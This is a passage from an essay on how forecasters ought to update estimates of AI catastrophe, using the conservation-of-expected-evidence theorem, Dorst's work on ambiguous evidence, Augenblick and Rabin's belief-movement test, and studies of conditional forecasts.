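A new argument can change people's minds even when they have observed nothing new about AI. Suppose the person in the worked example, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if it is slow, reads Harms's case that humanity gets only one try at any speed, and is persuaded to raise the slow-takeoff figure to 0.3. Gradual progress alone would have lowered their overall estimate from 0.40 to 0.33, but with the new figure it is 0.40 again.

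They are right to stay at 0.40, but gradual progress is still reassuring. With 0.3 in place of 0.2, their estimate before they saw any gradual progress should have been 0.45. They underestimated the danger at first, and gradual progress has since lowered the corrected estimate by five percentage points.

Carlsmith's move from 5% in 2021 to more than double that looks like the correction of an old mistake. The 5% implied that if he saw machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. Under the limit on large rises, his 2021 self should have given such a doubling at most an even chance. He doesn't try very hard to reconcile the two numbers.

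Carlsmith partly blames his gut, which he says tends not to react to things he already believes until he sees them. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith read about it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that experiments like this were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he had learned almost nothing new.

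This kind of mistake can make an estimate far too low. Carlsmith used GPT-6, then years away, as an example. Suppose someone was 80% sure it would be "scary smart", and put the probability of doom at 20% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, for an overall estimate of 18%. If seeing a scary smart GPT-6 would in fact have raised their probability to 50%, and they trusted that reaction, their estimate should have been 42% from the start. Carlsmith doesn't think people should trust every later reaction. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that doesn't give them a reason to think it more likely today.

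He also warns against using the theorem to protect an old estimate. A sceptic who once said one in five million might see something alarming and find that 20% now seems right, but settle on a much lower number because they had been so sure they would never reach 20%. The old mistake would then distort the new estimate, when the sceptic could just say "oops".

Someone whose estimate hasn't moved can also admit an earlier mistake, but they should say which number was wrong and why. If they find a mistake in their old reasoning every time good news arrives, and every correction raises their estimate, they are probably looking for mistakes only when they want a reason not to lower it.

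### Good days and bad days

Some days Carlsmith can't see how AI could go well, and other days the case for doom sounds suspiciously specific to him. Many people report similar swings. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the probability they give depends on which part they are thinking about.

Mood can hide an update as small as the one in the worked example. Suppose someone's daily answers vary around their settled view with a standard deviation of ten points, and gradual progress lowers the settled view by 6.7 points. If they give one answer before and one after, the second will be higher than the first about a third of the time. We would need many answers to detect the fall. Averaging 20 from before and 20 from after would reduce the noise in the comparison from about 14 points to about 3, as long as moods on different days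 were independent.

The theorem applies more naturally to a person's settled view than to their answer on any single day. Carlsmith wonders whether to handle volatility this way, so that a person's average over time satisfies the theorem even if their daily numbers don't. If so, mood can explain why one answer didn't fall, but not why the average of many answers didn't.

### Wrong in the same direction for years

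A forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction seems to be breaking the theorem. The US Congressional Budget Office repeatedly underestimated economic growth in the 1990s and repeatedly overestimated it after the 2008 financial crisis. Similarly, past errors in professional interest rate forecasts help predict later ones. Economists have traditionally taken such patterns as a sign that forecasters use information badly.

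Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) showed in *Learning About the Long Run* that perfectly rational forecasters could make the same errors. They simulated forecasters who updated correctly on every new figure but had to learn how the economy worked as they went. In 1951, these forecasters thought it unlikely that interest rates would drift far and stay there. This was reasonable because the United States had been on a gold or silver standard almost continuously since its founding, and rates had been fairly stable outside wartime. Rates then rose enormously over several decades and fell again. The simulated forecasts reproduced all the main anomalies in the real ones.

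The simulated forecasters learn slowly because quarterly changes reveal little about where rates will go over decades. In a separate simulation where Farmer and colleagues knew the true answer, forecasters were still far from it after 70 years. The anomalies disappeared if the forecasters' initial beliefs happened to be centred on the truth, and the errors changed direction if those beliefs were wrong in the opposite direction.

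These forecasters never violate conservation of expected evidence, because the theorem constrains only what people expect given their own probabilities. Someone who thinks a coin is probably fair, when it really lands heads 70% of the time, will keep seeing more heads than they expect. They can't predict which way they will update, although an onlooker who knows about the bias can.

So forecasters who moved their AI timelines earlier several years in a row may have been reasonable every time. Someone unmoved by gradual progress could use the same research to defend themselves, since a few smooth years may be as weak a guide to takeoff as a few quarters of data are to long-run interest rates. That would justify barely changing P(F), but they would also have to barely change it after a few fast years. The defence also fails once they notice a pattern in their own errors and expect it to continue,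 because then they should adjust now.

### Can ambiguous evidence excuse a predictable shift?

The MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that a rational person can sometimes expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose between Harvard and Oxford in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no idea who was right, but once he chose Oxford he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction.

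Dorst thinks such shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure what to make of it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. She knows that she got a solvable puzzle if a fair coin landed heads and an unsolvable one if it landed tails. If she thinks of "planet", she can be certain that it landed heads. If she finds nothing, there may be no word, or she may have missed it.

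In Dorst's model, half of the puzzles have no solution, Haley solves a quarter, and she misses the answer to the other quarter. When there is no word, her belief that there is one should fall to 1/3. When she misses a word, the letters still look a little like one, and her belief should rise to 2/3, although she can't be sure that she is picking up a real hint. Her average later belief is then

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.58

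She started at 0.50, so she can expect to become more confident of heads. But in every case her later belief is closer to the truth than 0.50, so Dorst thinks it is rational for her to try the puzzle.

Dorst tested this on real people. Half of them got solvable puzzles after heads, and the other half after tails. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but easy to interpret, and those groups moved apart much less. The experiment supports Dorst's account of how people drift, but it can't show whether they are rational to do so.

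*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* replies that Haley can have beliefs in advance about what she might notice, including a vague feeling that the letters look like a word. If she has a view on how often she gets that feeling when there is a word and when there isn't, she can update on the feeling, and the predictable shift disappears. Dorst's own calculation shows this for the simplest case, where she notices only whether she found a word. A quarter of the time her belief rises to 1, and the rest of the time it falls to 1/3, for an average of 0.50. People can't keep track of all this in practice. The critic accepts that their beliefs will drift as a result, but calls the drift a failure of rationality.

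A commenter on that essay tried to turn the drift into a guaranteed profit. Suppose Haley is at 50% on heads and expects to be at 52% after the puzzle. The commenter would pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 48 cents for the right to receive a matching tails ticket after the puzzle. Together they cost 98 cents and are certain to pay $1. Haley could refuse the second sale, because a tails ticket pays out half the time and so is worth 50 cents to her today. Someone who replied to the commenter asked why she would refuse 49 cents for something she expects to value at less a moment later. She would have to say that her later belief in heads, though closer to the truth in each case, will be too high on average. But if she knows that, she has a reason to correct it. This favours the critics, at least for people who have more than seven seconds to think.

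Dorst accepts that a person can't rationally be confident of a large shift in one direction if every update has to make their beliefs more accurate on every question. His theory permits such confidence only by relaxing that requirement, for example by letting Haley forget the details of each puzzle before she starts the next.

His theory still helps explain how worried people, or sceptics, might become more extreme without cheating at any step. Someone who expects reassuring arguments to be wrong will be good at finding their flaws. When they find a flaw, they can reject the argument, and when they don't, they may suspect that they missed one. This could explain some drift in how people read complicated evidence about alignment, but it is a poor reason to ignore a clear observation that they had already agreed would be reassuring.

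### How much real forecasters move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test of whether people update rationally that doesn't require knowing what evidence they saw. The test compares how much their beliefs move with how much more certain they become.

For a belief p, they measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the belief and adding up the squares. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, take someone watching two fair coin tosses who wants to know whether both will land heads:

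| Tosses | Belief that both are heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails first | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The first toss is tails half the time, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end.

On the same measure, someone who puts AI catastrophe at 40% has an uncertainty of 0.24, so they should expect a total movement of 0.24 by the time the question is settled. The person whose answers vary by ten points with their mood would reach that total in about a year of monthly answers, even if they learned nothing.

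Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% too much for the certainty they gained. Volunteers whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second, so excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait. Random error in the answers could explain the result only if its standard deviation were about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin found implausibly large. Errors of that size are more plausible for a question as hard to think about as AI catastrophe.

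Betting markets did much better. Prices on the Betfair exchange during sports matches moved 4.6% too much, or only 1.2% too much excluding the smallest trades. The probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

One person's swings can be enough to fail the test. A rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, and someone who swung between 40% and 60% every week would reach that limit in about 16 months. But Augenblick and Rabin also proved that very small movements by one person can never show irrationality. A belief that doesn't move passes the test, because both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero. The person may be waiting for one decisive piece of evidence.

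The test also doesn't work on someone's expected date for AGI, because it relies on probabilities staying between 0 and 1. Dates have no such limits, and large swings can be reasonable if very distant dates are possible. Moving a forecast by ten years and back again therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational.

Lena, who raised her estimate after bad news but wouldn't lower it after good news, could go undetected for some time. After good news her estimate doesn't change, so nothing looks wrong. After bad news it goes from 0.80 to 0.90, a movement of 0.01, while her uncertainty falls by 0.07. That is very little movement for such a large gain in certainty, but only a large set of such cases would show that she does this too often. Augenblick and Rabin note that a simpler test, which checks whether the average change is zero, should be better at catching people who always move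 towards the same answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies another simple check to language models, measuring how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief. For a rational reasoner, the starting belief should not predict the change at all.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If forecasts about AI are similar, people will tend to make too much of one quiet year and too little of stronger evidence, such as several years in which AI does nearly all AI research and progress still doesn't speed up.

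### What one unmoved number shows

An estimate that doesn't move after good news is weak evidence of one-sided reasoning. Suppose 100 people all put the probability of catastrophe at 40%. For 30 of them, takeoff speed makes no difference. Another 50 would update properly in both directions, and 20 would raise their estimates after bad news but never lower them after good news. After they all see gradual progress, the 30 and the 20 still say 40%, and so do 15 of the 50, because of mood or rounding. Of these 65 people, 20 are reasoning one-sidedly, so learning that someone's estimate hasn't moved raises the chance that they reason this way from 20% to only about 31%.

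We could learn much more from what the 100 people would have written beforehand. The 30 would have put 0.40 whether or not progress was gradual. The 50 would have put about 0.33 if it was and 0.50 if it wasn't. The 20 would have put 0.40 if it was and 0.50 if it wasn't, which can't average to 0.40 if both outcomes are possible, so we could see their mistake before any news arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) reports a study that collected answers of this kind from worried people and sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023, and its public data include each participant's conditional forecasts. In the researchers' illustration, the answer to one of the best questions would move a worried participant from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, that answer would remove only about 5% of the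 person's uncertainty on average. If even one of the best questions removes so little uncertainty, most pieces of news should barely change most estimates.

Conditional estimates are rough too. If someone's answers imply an average later estimate of 0.44 and they say 0.40 today, the difference may be noise. A pattern over many questions is harder to dismiss as noise. Suppose they answer 20 unrelated questions on different days, giving their current estimate afresh each time, and the implied average is higher than the current estimate on 17 of them. If their errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 17 of the 20 would err towards worry only about once in 800 tries. They should then either raise their current estimate or admit that good news would lower it more than they wrote down.
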